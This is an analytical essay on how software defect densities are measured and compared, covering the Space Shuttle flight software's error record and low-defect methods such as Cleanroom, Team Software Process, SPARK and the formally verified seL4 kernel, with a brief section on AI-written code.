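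Part of the age effect may come from the comparison itself. Users can report defects only after release, when the code is older, while developers probably do most of their testing on code they have just written. So the result doesn't show that old code has more defects. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite work in which fault density fell as a system matured. Both findings could be correct if old code has fewer defects but the remaining ones are those that tests tend to miss.

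Post-release defects also took longer to resolve, with the median time to close a report rising from 14 days to 25 in C and C++ and from 14 to 28 in Java. Cotroneo and colleagues do not give a defect density, and an escape rate cannot be calculated from their data. Post-release defects made up under 4% of those they classified, but they discarded unclear cases and designed their method to avoid wrong labels rather than to find every defect.

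### The maturity ladder

Humphrey's figures imply that organisations at level 5 deliver software with less than a seventh of the defects found at level 1. The article gives no source for them. The multipliers in Malaiya's slides fall more steeply, from 1.5 at level 1 to 0.05 at level 5, a ratio of 30 to 1. Malaiya attributes them to data from Jones, Keene and Motorola.

Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012), in *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density*, tested the effect of maturity on 61 projects and found it to be much smaller. Projects averaged 13.9 defects per KLOC at level 1, 12.1 at level 3 and 11.7 at level 5, so the level 1 average was only 1.2 times the level 5 average. The difference was statistically significant between levels 1 and 3 but not between levels 3 and 5. Projects from companies without a rating averaged 13.5. In a separate set of 93 NASA projects, Shah found that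 low-maturity projects averaged about 1.4 times the defect density of high-maturity ones.

The 61 projects may not be a fair test of the ladder, because it is unclear which defects were counted. The paper describes them as delivered defects, but Shah's thesis calls them "found". If the count includes defects found during testing, a mature organisation could find as many as an immature one and still deliver far fewer. Better management probably does reduce delivered defects, but these sources don't show by how much.

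### Jones's national averages

Jones's company supplied the data on the 61 projects, and Jones is also the source of the US averages for defects introduced and delivered. In DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)*, the software tester Michael Bolton compared seven of Jones's presentations, dated from 2000 to 2013. All seven had a slide of "U.S. Averages for Software Quality" with identical numbers, including the 1.25 design defects per function point. Several of the talks were titled as surveys of the state of the art in that year.

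Bolton also found that Jones had changed the definition of the main quantity, a program's "defect potential". A 1997 book defined it as the sum of all defects found in development and use, while the 2008 edition defined it as the "probable number" of defects. The numbers on the slide stayed the same even though the definition had changed from a count to an estimate.

Jones called this kind of data "clearly biased" in the 1997 book, because very few companies track defects precisely enough, and wrote in the 2008 edition that only a few leading companies such as IBM, Motorola and AT&T have it. Such companies probably deliver fewer defects than most, which would make the averages too optimistic for the country as a whole. The numbers on the unchanged slide may have been right in 2000, but they gave audiences in 2013 no evidence of how software had changed since then. Jones's data remain unusual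 in separating defects by origin, and Jones let outside researchers analyse some of the project records.

Some of the figures in those records may also come partly from a formula, perhaps the company's proprietary method for converting function points into lines of code. The nine projects at level 1 had a mean of 13.9 defects per KLOC and a standard deviation of 0.25, about 2% of the mean. Nine independent projects would be unlikely to agree so closely. In the review of 109 projects, the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

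Jones may also be the source of other well-known figures. At 100 lines of code per function point, his 0.75 delivered defects per function point equals 7.5 per KLOC, exactly Humphrey's figure for level 1. This could be a coincidence, but if Humphrey's figure is a conversion of Jones's, the two are not independent evidence. The mean of 7.47 in the review by Shah and colleagues, which comes from other researchers' papers, is weaker support for both figures than it seems, because coding defects make up only 0.09 of Jones's 0.75, or 0.9 per KLOC at the same conversion.

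### Why the averages differ so much

Counting rules alone could produce many of the large differences between published averages.

| Choice of what to count | Example | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Defects from testing, or from released software | Microsoft, in Malaiya: 10–20 against 0.5 per KLOC | 20 to 40 times |
| Defects of every origin, or coding defects only | Jones: 0.75 against 0.09 per function point | 8 times |
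| Defects seen in a year by 10 million users, or by one | The Ganssle Group: 90% against 12% of those delivered | 7.5 times |
| All defects present, or those a static analysis tool finds | Nichols and colleagues: yields of 11% to 37% | 3 to 9 times |

Two of these choices together could produce a fiftyfold difference. The user figures for a 100 KLOC product come from Jones's data and probably from a model, so the exact factor is doubtful, but the direction is clear because more users try more combinations of inputs.

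To see real differences between programs, we need defect counts that follow the same rules. Galinac Grbac and colleagues come closest to this, with data on five releases of one product from one company. Post-release density varied by a factor of four between releases, from 0.20 to 0.83 per KLOC. They also cite a study of seven projects in which pre-release densities ranged from 1.95 to 10.16 and post-release densities from 0.013 to 0.824. Unequal testing or use could account for part of the variation even in these data.

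The best-supported real difference is between parts of the same program. In all ten telephone projects, a small share of the modules held most of the faults. Large projects also had lower defect densities in both of Shah's samples, though the delay in finding their defects may exaggerate the gap. The evidence that programming language or open development matters is weaker because the two overlap so much in the review.

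### AI-written code

None of these datasets gives a defect rate for AI-written code. The papers in the review by Shah and colleagues date from 2011 or earlier, and Coverity's figures end in 2014. Cotroneo and colleagues studied more recent software but did not record whether a person or an AI wrote each function.

They cite a forecast that by 2027 a quarter of the defects reaching users will result from a lack of human oversight of AI-generated code. Even if the forecast is correct, we could not infer from it whether AI makes more mistakes than people do. If AI wrote half of all new code and caused a quarter of the defects, its code would have a lower defect density than human code.

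Cotroneo and colleagues expect AI to make escaped defects more common. They argue that language models often write plausible code that omits unusual cases or breaks project-specific assumptions, and that AI also makes code change faster. Their data only partly support the concern about faster change, because frequent change was clearly associated with post-release defects in C and C++ but not in Java.

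The measured defect density of AI-written code would also depend on how many lines the AI used for a given task. Rates for human programmers are a closer comparison for objectives that people write by hand.

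## The Space Shuttle flight software record

The programmers who wrote the flight software for NASA's Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, have the most famous record for accuracy of any human programmers. The programme's own records show that the software contained hundreds of errors during its first years of service, although journalists and textbook writers have described it as free of defects. A few of those errors could have killed a crew, but no crew ever encountered a life-threatening software error in flight.

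### Four identical computers and a backup

When the Shuttle's pilots moved the stick, computers sent the signals to the control surfaces and thrusters. The pilots had no mechanical link to either. In SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross*, a technical manager at the contractor United Space Alliance says that in some parts of a flight, 120 milliseconds without control could be enough to lose the vehicle.

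The main program was the Primary Avionics Software System (PASS). The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) puts it at about 420,000 lines of source code, with another 1.4 million lines on the ground for building and testing it. Four computers ran identical copies of PASS and compared results every 3 to 4 milliseconds, and the operating system could drop a computer that failed. This protected the crew against broken hardware but not against a fault in PASS itself, which would make all four computers go wrong in the same way at the same moment.

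A fifth computer therefore ran a different program, the Backup Flight Software. IBM wrote PASS, and Rockwell wrote the backup, which contained only what a crew would need to complete ascent or entry and keep control in orbit. As of 1996, no crew had needed to switch to it in flight.

Having two programs also made faults possible between them. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first scheduled launch, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup and could not. Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that a very small fault made it impossible to start the fifth computer properly while PASS was already running in the other four. The Shuttle flew two days later. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), outside reviewers reported four more problems between the two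 programs over the next decade. All four were potentially fatal, and one could have shut down all the main engines.

### How the software was written

*They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996), an article in the business magazine Fast Company, is the popular account of the process. About a third of the work took place before anyone wrote code, when NASA and the contractor agreed on a written specification of exactly what the new code should do. Neither side could alter the specification alone, and no programmer could change a line unless it called for the change. To let the Shuttle navigate by GPS, the group changed 6,366 lines, or 1.5% of the program, and the specification for that change ran to 2,500 pages.

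Programmers then inspected designs and code before building a release. The National Research Council reported in 1993 that each contractor divided the work among groups under separate managers. One group checked that designs matched the requirements, another wrote the code, a third tested it, and a fourth made sure that only approved modules went into a release. At IBM, the testers and programmers competed to find errors, and the programmers began holding formal inspections partly so that the testers would have no errors left to find.

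A separate company, Intermetrics, examined the software again, concentrating on ascent and descent. NASA planned to cut this independent check in the 1993 fiscal year, but kept it after the National Research Council's committee judged the process inadequate without it. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), who studied the 22 versions that NASA released up to 1999, also concluded that the independent check was worthwhile.

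A release took up to 28 months to develop, and a new one came out about once a year, so work on several overlapped. After delivery, NASA spent another six to nine months testing the release with flight hardware and training crews on it before it flew.

When anyone found a fault, the contractor took four steps:

1. Remove the fault.
2. Identify its root cause.
3. Correct the weakness in the process that had let it through.
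4. Search the rest of the software for similar faults.

Fishman gives an example in which the last step was useful. In software for crew training, a rounding error stopped the Shuttle's robot arm when its wrist came close to a full rotation. The group looked for other code with the same pattern and found eight cases, seven of them harmless. The eighth, in the routine that pointed the main antenna, could have cut off communications with the ground at a critical time.

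Citing IBM's figures, the National Research Council reported in 1993 that IBM's checks caught about 80% of errors before each new version was built and 98% before its first release. In 1996, Fishman gave figures of 85% before formal testing and 99.9% before delivery. The 98% and 99.9% figures are higher than Jones's US average of 85%, but they leave out errors that had not yet been found, some of which stayed hidden for decades.

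The programmers did not have all of this when they wrote the original software. In *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, Orr (2015) recalls checking one function that took 18 hours to run on the test equipment. Orr had three hours of machine time each weekend, so a single run took six or seven weeks. Test equipment remained scarce until NASA finished replacing the Shuttles' computers in 1991.

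### Reconciling "bug-free" with 300 errors

Fishman called the software "bug-free" and wrote that it never crashed. He reported that the last three versions had one error each, that the last eleven had 17 in total, and that a commercial program of the same complexity would have had 5,000. The stronger claim of "0 defects in 500,000 lines" overstates both the length and the quality of PASS.

Orr's records, by contrast, show that before the first flight the programme logged 2,764 errors in 16 major releases that IBM had sent out for integrated testing, crew training and checks on the vehicle. When Challenger broke up in January 1986, in an accident unrelated to software, PASS still contained more than 300 errors that people would find over the next 25 years. Orr's reliability data put the number of latent errors in 1988 at 290, of which 16 caused failures that year. As late as 2009, people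 were finding errors that dated from before 1981.

The table divides each count by 420,000 lines. The program's length changed over the years, so the densities are approximate.

| What was counted | Number | Per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in releases before the first flight (Orr) | 2,764 | 6.6 |
| Errors present in January 1986 and found later (Orr) | Over 300 | Over 0.7 |
| Latent errors in 1988 (Orr) | 290 | 0.7 |
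| Errors that surfaced as failures during 1988 (Orr) | 16 | 0.04 |
| Average for each of the last eleven versions (Fishman) | 1.5 | 0.004 |
| Each of the last three versions (Fishman) | 1 | 0.002 |
| Life-threatening errors met in flight (Orr) | 0 | 0 |

The density for 1988 is 290 times the density for "one error per version", yet both can be correct, because errors can be counted in two ways. Suppose a programmer made a mistake in 1979 that nobody noticed until 2009. Anyone who wants to know what was in the software at a given time has to count it in every version that flew in between. A manager who wants to know how well the team is working will count it once, against the version that introduced it, and not against the later versions that still contained it. The programme recorded when its most serious errors were introduced and when they were found. Fishman does not explain what it meant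 for a version to "have" an error, but only the manager's way of counting fits Orr's data.

Errors counted that way should be divided by the number of lines that changed, not by all 420,000. A release usually altered about a tenth of the code. One error in 42,000 new or changed lines is 0.02 per KLOC, ten times the density that Fishman's figures suggest. Zelkowitz and Rus warn that some traditional measures of defect detection don't apply to a system with so many releases, and this may be one reason.

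Errors in recent versions also had less time to surface. Orr's rule was that about 6% of the existing errors surfaced as failures each year, which is close to the 16 out of 290 in 1988. At that rate half the errors in a program would remain after 11 years and about 18% after 28 years, which fits the discovery in 2009 of errors from before 1981. If the rule held for new errors too, a two-year-old version with one known error would contain eight or nine in total. The true number may be lower, because new errors probably surface faster than old ones, which have already survived years of testing. Still, the newer versions' shorter time in use could explain part of the improvement that Fishman reports, from an average of 1.75 errors in the eight older versions to one in the three newest.

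We can also use the rule to estimate how many errors PASS contained when Fishman called it bug-free. If 6% of the 290 errors surfaced and were fixed each year, and nobody found any others or introduced new ones, about 177 would have remained in 1996, or 0.4 per KLOC. This estimate is rough because reviewers also found errors by reading the code, and each release added a few new ones.

Orr's figure of more than 300 errors is a minimum, because it includes only those that somebody eventually found, but most of them were minor. The programme graded severity from 1, which could mean losing the vehicle or control of it, to 5, which covered matters such as breaches of programming standards. Severity 4 included paperwork mistakes. If the 290 included errors of every grade, fewer than 0.7 per KLOC were faults that could make the program misbehave.

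### Comparing the Shuttle with ordinary software

Fishman compares one error per version of the Shuttle software with 5,000 in commercial software, but the article gives no source for the second figure. It equals 12 errors per KLOC, nearly three times the median post-release density of 4.3 that Shah and colleagues found. The comparison also sets the errors one version added against all the errors in a whole product. Comparing 5,000 with the 290 errors latent in the Shuttle software in 1988 reduces the Shuttle's advantage from 5,000 times to 17 times. At the median density of 4.3, a program of this length would have about 1,800 known defects, and the advantage would be six times.

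Even that may be unfair to the Shuttle, because those errors took 25 years of determined searching to find, and most companies look for a year or less. The 16 errors that surfaced in 1988 come to 0.04 per KLOC. Fenton and Ohlsson's two telephone switching releases had 0.27 and 0.63 per KLOC across site tests and their first year of use, 7 to 17 times as many. However, the telephone releases were new, while much of PASS had already been in service for seven years. The Shuttle also did not fly until late September that year, and most of the 16 failures probably took place in simulators and laboratories.

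The Shuttle's record was better than average by a factor of around ten. *The Legacy of Space Shuttle Flight Software* (Hickey, Klausman and colleagues, 2011) credits it with "one of the lowest software defect rates in the industry", which is easier to defend than "bug-free". Orr was one of the paper's four authors.

### The abort that froze four computers

On 30 September 1981 the crew of the second Shuttle flight were practising in the simulator in Houston because a fuel spill had knocked tiles off their vehicle and delayed the launch. In the scenario they chose, all three main engines failed on the way up and they had to cross the Atlantic to land at Rota in Spain. They were about to dump fuel when all four PASS computers stopped, and a large X appeared on every display that PASS controlled. After ten seconds the backup took over successfully.

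Orr describes how it happened:

1. During some aborts, PASS opens and closes valves so that the small jets that steer the Shuttle can burn propellant from the tanks of its larger manoeuvring engines. One part of the program, the interconnect module, handles this over several passes. A case number determines which section of the module runs next.
2. The second engine failed, and the module began its work. The third engine failed about a second later, before the module had finished its opening sequence. PASS started the module again without resetting the case number.
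3. The case number was now invalid. The programmers had not included a check for this, so the computer jumped to an arbitrary point in unrelated code and carried on from there.
4. That code eventually altered the program status word, which holds the address of the next instruction and the settings for interrupts. It set a flag for an arithmetic overflow and switched on an interrupt that normally stayed off.
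5. The operating system detected the interrupt, logged it and restored the status word, which still contained the flag. It then detected the same interrupt again. The loop repeated every 345 microseconds, and nothing else on the computer could run.

The identical copies did not help, because each computer ran the same code on the same inputs. The fault was also in the software on the first Shuttle flight five months earlier. Orr estimates the chance that it would have affected that flight at less than 1 in 240, because all three engines would have had to fail and the computers would have had to detect the third failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second.

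Following its usual steps, the programme fixed the fault, then audited every function that needs more than one pass to finish. For each one, engineers asked what the code would do if its data changed halfway through, or if it restarted early or stopped before finishing.

The audit missed a similar fault in the same interconnect function. If a second engine failed within 1.5 seconds of the valves starting to move for a less severe abort, PASS could fire the steering jets with no propellant and lose them. Switching to the backup would not have saved the crew, because the valves would already have been in the wrong positions. An analyst had apparently examined the right variable but "explained away" the problem because the requirements for the two types of abort were confusing. According to Orr's list, the fault flew on 24 missions before IBM found it in March 1986 while working on a change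 for the new computers.

This is a serious limit on the four-step process. Searching for similar faults worked for the robot arm because the programmers could recognise a rounding pattern in the code. In the valve case the audit found the right place, but someone then had to judge whether the dangerous sequence of events could happen, and got it wrong.

### Other errors that could have killed a crew

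Nobody recorded the severity of errors before the first flight. Afterwards, about 1 in 50 errors in the ascent and entry software threatened the crew or vehicle. Orr applies that ratio to the 2,764 earlier errors and estimates that about 55 of them did too. The same ratio would predict about six such errors among the roughly 300 left in 1986. In the 32 months after Challenger, while the Shuttle was grounded, engineers found five that had already flown. Orr lists no further life-threatening error in flown software after flights resumed in 1988.

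Orr counts 17 severity 1 errors in code released since 1981. Crews were never exposed to 11 of these. Engineers fixed seven before they flew, one was present only on a launch attempt that NASA called off, and three were in dormant code. The other six flew in code that a crew could have used. In 1993, the National Research Council counted 16 reports, and eight errors in code used in flight. The two sources disagree about at least one error, in data that PASS sent to the backup. The Council wrote that the Shuttle flew with it, but Orr lists it as never flown.

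The defect most likely to cause a disaster was the one present during the abandoned launch attempt. When the Shuttle dropped its boosters and its external fuel tank, PASS sent an "arm" command and then a "fire" command to the master events controller. Changes to the software since 1981 had gradually shifted its timing, and by flight STS-41D there was a 1 in 6 chance that the gap between the two commands would be wrong. On 26 June 1984, the crew were on the pad with this software when the computers stopped the launch six seconds before lift-off, for another reason. IBM noticed the timing problem in July. Engineers at first believed that the controller would still work, but a hardware test in late August, just before the next attempt, showed that it would not. NASA delayed the launch, corrected the software and flew on 30 August.

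Some of the other mistakes were very simple. In 1982 programmers replaced a fixed limit of 0.05 g with a value that NASA could adjust for each mission. The value supplied was 1.61, which is 0.05 g in feet per second squared, but the program read it as 1.61 g. In one kind of emergency fuel dump, PASS would then have fired the steering jets for too long and used up their propellant. The change went out after a code inspection but no testing. A crew found the problem in the simulator before the software flew.

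In another case, someone had set the number of engines previously running to 0 instead of 3. This mattered only if an engine failed within 40 milliseconds of the boosters igniting, and Orr puts the chance of that at around 1 in 100,000. The error was in the flight software from the first mission to the loss of Challenger, and a contractor found it in 1988 by reading the code.

Tests could also run faulty code without revealing the fault. One module was missing a pair of statements that should have grouped several instructions. If an astronaut typed an invalid number on a certain display, the correct error message appeared, but PASS also overwrote tables that it needed to keep running. Unit testers had run both branches of the code, but they weren't recording data outside the module, where the damage occurred. Later testers saw the correct message and were satisfied.

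People found ten of the 17 severity 1 errors by running the software and the other seven by analysing it without running it. None were found in flight. Most would occur only with an unusual combination of hardware failures and timing, and the National Research Council thought the process was weakest in dealing with such conditions. Apart from a few specific checks, inspectors paid little attention to crew mistakes, equipment failures and other abnormal situations. The Council cited Herbert Hecht's study of two Shuttle releases, which concluded that handling rare conditions better could prevent over half of all failures and more than two-thirds of the most serious ones.

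### Failures in orbit and the estimated risk

Less serious errors did reach crews. According to the National Research Council, 12 of them had caused trouble in flight by early 1993. Three threatened the mission, and crews or controllers worked around the other nine. NASA also knowingly flew with some errors. For one flight in 1992, it had issued 50 waivers, each accepting a known condition as a tolerable risk. Three of the waivers were for errors that would have been life-threatening if established procedures or design limits had not ruled out the circumstances that would trigger them.

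The best-known in-flight case occurred in 1992, when a rendezvous calculation failed to converge as the crew of Endeavour were trying to reach an Intelsat satellite. The program mixed numbers stored at two levels of precision. An IBM manager said that the software was properly coded and had passed its tests, which was true, because the specification had set the precision of those variables. Intermetrics had already found more than 3,400 mixed-precision assignments in PASS. To save money, NASA had limited the detailed follow-up to safety-critical functions, which did not include the rendezvous calculation.

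United Space Alliance (2001), which had taken over the software, stated that nobody had discovered a critical error in flight and that no software error had kept a mission from meeting an objective. This statement is compatible with the Council's list, since a threatened mission may still succeed, but it does not establish how many errors were in the code.

NASA also estimated how likely a software error was to destroy a Shuttle. Orr quotes figures from an analysis that Teri Hamlin of NASA published in 2011:

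| Flight | Loss of crew and vehicle, all causes | Loss through a flight software error on ascent |
|---|---|---|
| STS-1 (1981) | 1 in 12 | 1 in 600 |
| STS-133 (2011) | 1 in 90 | 1 in 4,400 |

The software risk and the total risk both fell by a factor of about seven, so software made up about 2% of the danger at both dates. The two software figures cover slightly different events. The first Shuttle had ejection seats, and the 1 in 600 is the chance that the software would fail and the seats would then fail to save the crew. The chance of a software failure alone must have been higher, so the software improved more than the table suggests.

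These estimates come from a model, and 135 flights are too few to test them well. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 600 for every flight, the chance of never losing a Shuttle to software would have been 80%. At 1 in 4,400, it would have been 97%. Thirty years without a software disaster was therefore likely under either estimate. The better evidence for improvement is that engineers found no more life-threatening errors in flown code after 1988.

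### Leveson on the myth and the achievement

Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, chaired the National Research Council's 1993 committee. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she writes that a "mythology" has grown up around the Shuttle software, and that claims of "perfect", "bug-free" or "zero-defects" software are untrue. She made the same objection in a 2013 book chapter, which the blog post *Once upon a time... there was perfect software* (2014) presents alongside Fishman's article.

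Leveson nevertheless considers the software a remarkable achievement, better than the software from more recent projects of similar difficulty, and proof that software does not have to be as unreliable as it usually is. One reason was that NASA, after difficult experiences on earlier spacecraft, ran the software work directly instead of leaving it to the company that built the vehicle. Leveson also credits the detailed requirements, the thorough testing and reviews, and a culture that persuaded experienced people to stay and teach others. The computers' small memories helped too, because they left no room for the new features that customers tend to keep adding.

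Others attribute the success to having one customer, a narrow task and a willingness to put quality ahead of cost. Leveson replies that several large US government projects had a single customer and plenty of money and still failed, including new systems for the tax service, the FBI and air traffic control. This shows that those advantages are not enough. It does not show that NASA's control made the difference, because the Shuttle team, unlike the failed projects, also spent three decades correcting one program that changed little between releases.

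The workforce may also have been less stable than Fishman's article suggests. Fishman describes a calm office of long-serving staff, but *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* (Orr, 2010) reports problems with morale and staff turnover during the programme. These were worst between 1993 and 1998, as aerospace companies merged, and Fishman visited in the middle of that period.

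## Other programs with very low defect rates

The Shuttle team spent three decades correcting one program, but other groups have reported about 0.1 defects per KLOC or less in programs that took only a few years to write. They credit their methods for the low rates. IBM's Cleanroom and SEI's Team Software Process rely on disciplined people reading code before anyone runs it. The British company Praxis added mathematical specifications and tools that check code against them. The teams behind the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler proved that their code meets its specification. In nearly every case, the people who published the defect count had also developed the method or written the program.

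### Cleanroom

IBM developed Cleanroom in the early 1980s and named it after the dust-free rooms used in hardware manufacturing. The aim is to keep defects out rather than to remove them later, and the programmers never run or even compile their own code. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, divide the work among separate teams:

1. A specification team defines the program's response to every possible sequence of inputs and estimates how often users will do each thing.
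2. The team splits the program into increments that a user could run, seldom longer than 10,000 lines.
3. A development team designs and writes each increment. After each step, the team argues in a group review that the result does exactly what the previous description requires.
4. A certification team compiles the code and tests it with cases drawn at random, in proportion to expected use. It estimates the average time between failures and sends any faults back to the developers.

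The arguments in the third step are proofs checked by people rather than computers. A large program has far too many paths to examine one by one, but it consists of a limited number of sequences, branches and loops. The team compares each of these with a written statement of its purpose.

*Processes to Produce Secure Software* (Redwine and Davis, 2004) includes a small example in which Richard Linger and Stacy Prowell specify the software for a combination safe. Writing out the possible sequences of events exposes two requirements missing from the original list, such as the rule that switching the power back on cancels all earlier events. But the printed example still contains mistakes. One requirement gives the combination four digits, and another has the safe unlock after three. The final code opens the lock but does not record that it is open, although the table it comes from requires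 both. A textbook illustration does not get a full team review, but reviewers would have to catch mistakes like these.

Cobb and Mills justify random testing with data that Ed Adams collected on nine widely used IBM products. About 62% of the fixes dealt with rare faults that together caused only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see, while 1.4% of the fixes dealt with faults that caused 54% of them. Tests that imitate real use tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first, so they can make a program much more reliable while leaving many rare faults in it. How many of those rare faults appear later depends on the number of users. Adams's rarest faults appeared about once in 5,000 years of use. If 100 people used the program continuously, such a fault would appear once in 50 years, but with 100,000 people it would appear 20 times a year.

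The figure of 0.1 defects per KLOC comes from a table of seven projects that Cobb and Mills label a "selected sample". Only one of the seven, an 80 KLOC commercial product, has a defect rate from after release. This is almost certainly IBM's COBOL Structuring Facility, which reorganises tangled programs written in the business language COBOL, because *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, by Linger, gives the same rate for it and the other details match. Linger and Prowell later reported the exact count of seven minor errors in 85 KLOC during the first three years of use, or 0.08 per KLOC. All three publications therefore describe one program by a team of six, and none gives the number of customers who used it. Only 52,000 lines were new in the version that Linger described, and dividing the seven errors by those lines alone would give 0.13 per KLOC.

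Linger's other rates come from testing. In more than half a million lines of Cleanroom code, testers found an average of 3.3 errors per KLOC, counting from the first time anyone ran the code. Linger puts conventional software at 30 to 50 errors per KLOC, counted from the same point.

Cobb and Mills also list two programs in which nobody ever found a failure. One was the software for IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter, which had millions of users over six years. However, a typist who could fix a fault by switching the machine off and on had little reason to report it. The same table lists no defects in any Shuttle flight, which is hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's list of in-flight errors.

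Linger and Prowell report up to 0.4 defects per KLOC for projects that used only part of the method. In one of these, a 20-KLOC real-time system, users found eight minor defects in a year.

### The Team Software Process

Engineers who use the Team Software Process plan each project in nine meetings over four days. In the fifth meeting, they estimate how many defects they will introduce and remove at each stage, and calculate how many will be left at the end. They compare their defect logs with this plan every week. A team that expects to introduce 100 defects per KLOC and wants to deliver 0.06 has to remove 99.94% of them.

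Noopur Davis of SEI, writing in the same collection as Linger and Prowell, reports that teams averaged that 0.06, with a range from 0 to 0.2. Davis took the data from conference presentations by 13 organisations, covering more than 20 projects. The organisations counted their own defects, and not all of them reported this measure. Davis does not say how many users the products had or how long anyone looked for defects after delivery. That period may sometimes have been very short. Hill Air Force Base, one of the 13, published its first results for a flight-planning program while the customer was still testing it, and could say only that nobody had reported a defect so far.

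Many of the projects may also have been too small to give a reliable estimate of such a low rate. They ranged from 600 to 110,000 new or changed lines. If a team's true rate were 1 delivered defect per KLOC, about 17 times the reported average, a 600-line program from that team would still have a 55% chance of containing no defects, assuming defects occur at random. Davis appears to have averaged the reported rates without weighting them by program size, so a 600-line program with no defects would count as much as a 110,000-line program.

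Davis compares the 0.06 with 7.5 defects per KLOC for typical software, which is more than 100 times as high. The 7.5 comes mostly from Jones's data, so it includes much more than coding defects. Davis also cites Jones for a figure of 1.05 at maturity level 5, so Humphrey's figures for the maturity levels almost certainly come from Jones too.

*The Team Software Process (TSP)* (McAndrews, 2000) provides better evidence of improvement because it compares each organisation's results with its own earlier work. At all four organisations studied, teams found significantly fewer defects per KLOC in system-level tests after adopting the process. This supports a real benefit, but it doesn't establish a particular defect rate after release.

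### Correctness by construction

Praxis calls its method correctness by construction. Anthony Hall and Rod Chapman, who worked there, describe the process in the volume edited by Redwine and Davis:

1. Agree the requirements with users in ordinary language.
2. Write a specification of everything the program does, including its response to errors. This is usually in a formal notation such as Z, which gives every statement an exact mathematical meaning.
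3. Design the program and specify its separate modules.
4. Write the code in a language that tools can analyse. For critical parts this is often SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada that leaves out ambiguous features.
5. Run the analysis tools, have people review the code, and then test the program against the specification.

When anyone finds a fault, the team returns to the document where it arose and reworks everything that followed. Praxis does almost no unit testing, which it considers expensive and ineffective compared with proof and static analysis.

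The ticketing program's refund rule can illustrate the proof step. In SPARK, a programmer could declare the rule like this:

```
function Full_Refund (Days : Natural) return Boolean;
--# return Days >= 14;
```

The second line is an annotation, which the compiler ignores and the proof tools read. If the programmer then writes `return Days > 14;` in the function itself, the tools have to show that the two conditions agree for every possible number of days. They disagree at 14, so the proof fails even if no tester thinks to try that value. But the proof would succeed if the annotation contained the same mistake.

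SPARK also prevents programmers from using a variable before giving it a value. They can prove that their code is free of a common security flaw, writing beyond the end of a block of memory. These guarantees rule out whole classes of defect without depending on a reviewer's attention.

Hall and Chapman give results for five projects.

| Program | Year | KLOC | Defects per KLOC | Defects counted |
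|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDIS, air traffic information | 1992 | 197 | 0.75 | About 148, over an unknown period |
| SHOLIS, helicopter safety at sea | 1997 | 27 | 0.22 | 6 in three years of service |
| MULTOS CA, smartcard certificates | 1999 | 100 | 0.04 | 4 in a one-year warranty period |
| Project A, military stores | 2001 | 39 | 0.05 | 2 in two years, before operational use |
| Project B, access control | 2003 | 10 | Unknown | None so far, during evaluation |

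Praxis's later defect counts cover much less use than its earlier ones, so the almost twentyfold drop in its rates over a decade may overstate its improvement. When Praxis published the table, CDIS had been running at London's air traffic control centre for over 11 years, while Project A had not yet entered service. SHOLIS had 0.07 defects per KLOC per year, MULTOS CA 0.04 and Project A 0.03. The Shuttle software had 0.04 in 1988, and the COBOL Structuring Facility averaged 0.03.

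These programs also had few users. MULTOS CA is the central authority that issues certificates for one smartcard system. The Ganssle Group's figure for a product of this size with one user is that only 12% of defects appear in the first year of use. If that held for MULTOS CA, its four known defects would imply a total of about 33, or 0.3 per KLOC. The 12% figure may not suit a system that runs constantly, but 0.04 per KLOC is clearly a minimum because it counts only the known defects.

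Tokeneer is an access-control system of about 10,000 lines that Praxis built for the US National Security Agency. It matches Project B in purpose, size and productivity. The agency released the code and its documents in 2008 as an example of how to write zero-defect software. In *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, Spinellis (2008) found a likely logic error in under an hour, in the second file examined.

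The suspected error concerns a variable that should become true if anything goes wrong while the system maintains its audit log. After most operations, the program updates it as in the first line below, but after deleting a log file it uses the second:

```
AuditSystemFault := AuditSystemFault or not OK;
AuditSystemFault := AuditSystemFault and not OK;
```

With "or", the variable stays true once a fault has occurred. With "and", a successful deletion erases the record of an earlier fault, and a failed deletion is recorded only if there was already a fault. Spinellis invited readers to prove this reading wrong, so the error is probable but not confirmed. The error is as small as the one in the refund line. A proof tool can catch such a mistake only if someone has stated the rule formally, and Praxis lets each project decide how much to prove.

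Jim Woodcock, Emine Aydal and Rod Chapman reported in 2010 that people had found five errors in Tokeneer. In their own tests, they then found nine behaviours they called anomalous. Five errors in 10,000 lines is 0.5 per KLOC, ten times the rate for Project A. Tokeneer's code may be no worse than Project A's, because researchers had been deliberately searching it for errors.

### Proving a whole program

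A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, and a fault in it can crash every program on the machine. seL4 is a small kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof of its correctness, checked with a program called Isabelle.

They began with an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do. They also wrote a prototype, translated it into a more detailed specification, and then wrote the C code by hand for speed. The proof connects these layers and shows that the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids. The kernel therefore cannot crash by following an invalid pointer or get stuck in an endless loop. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language worked correctly.

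While proving that the C code matched the detailed specification, the team found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16 of these. The 160 bugs come to 18 per KLOC, so the programmers had made mistakes at a fairly ordinary rate. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update after a change. The result shows that many simple mistakes can survive in code that people are already using. It does not show that testing generally misses 90% of bugs, because a commercial kernel would probably have had more testing by that stage.

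A compiler can introduce faults into correct programs when it translates them. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France wrote a C compiler, CompCert, and used the proof checker Coq to prove that the translated program behaves only as the original allows. The guarantee applies to programs whose meaning the C language fully defines, and in early versions it did not cover the part of the compiler that first reads the source code.

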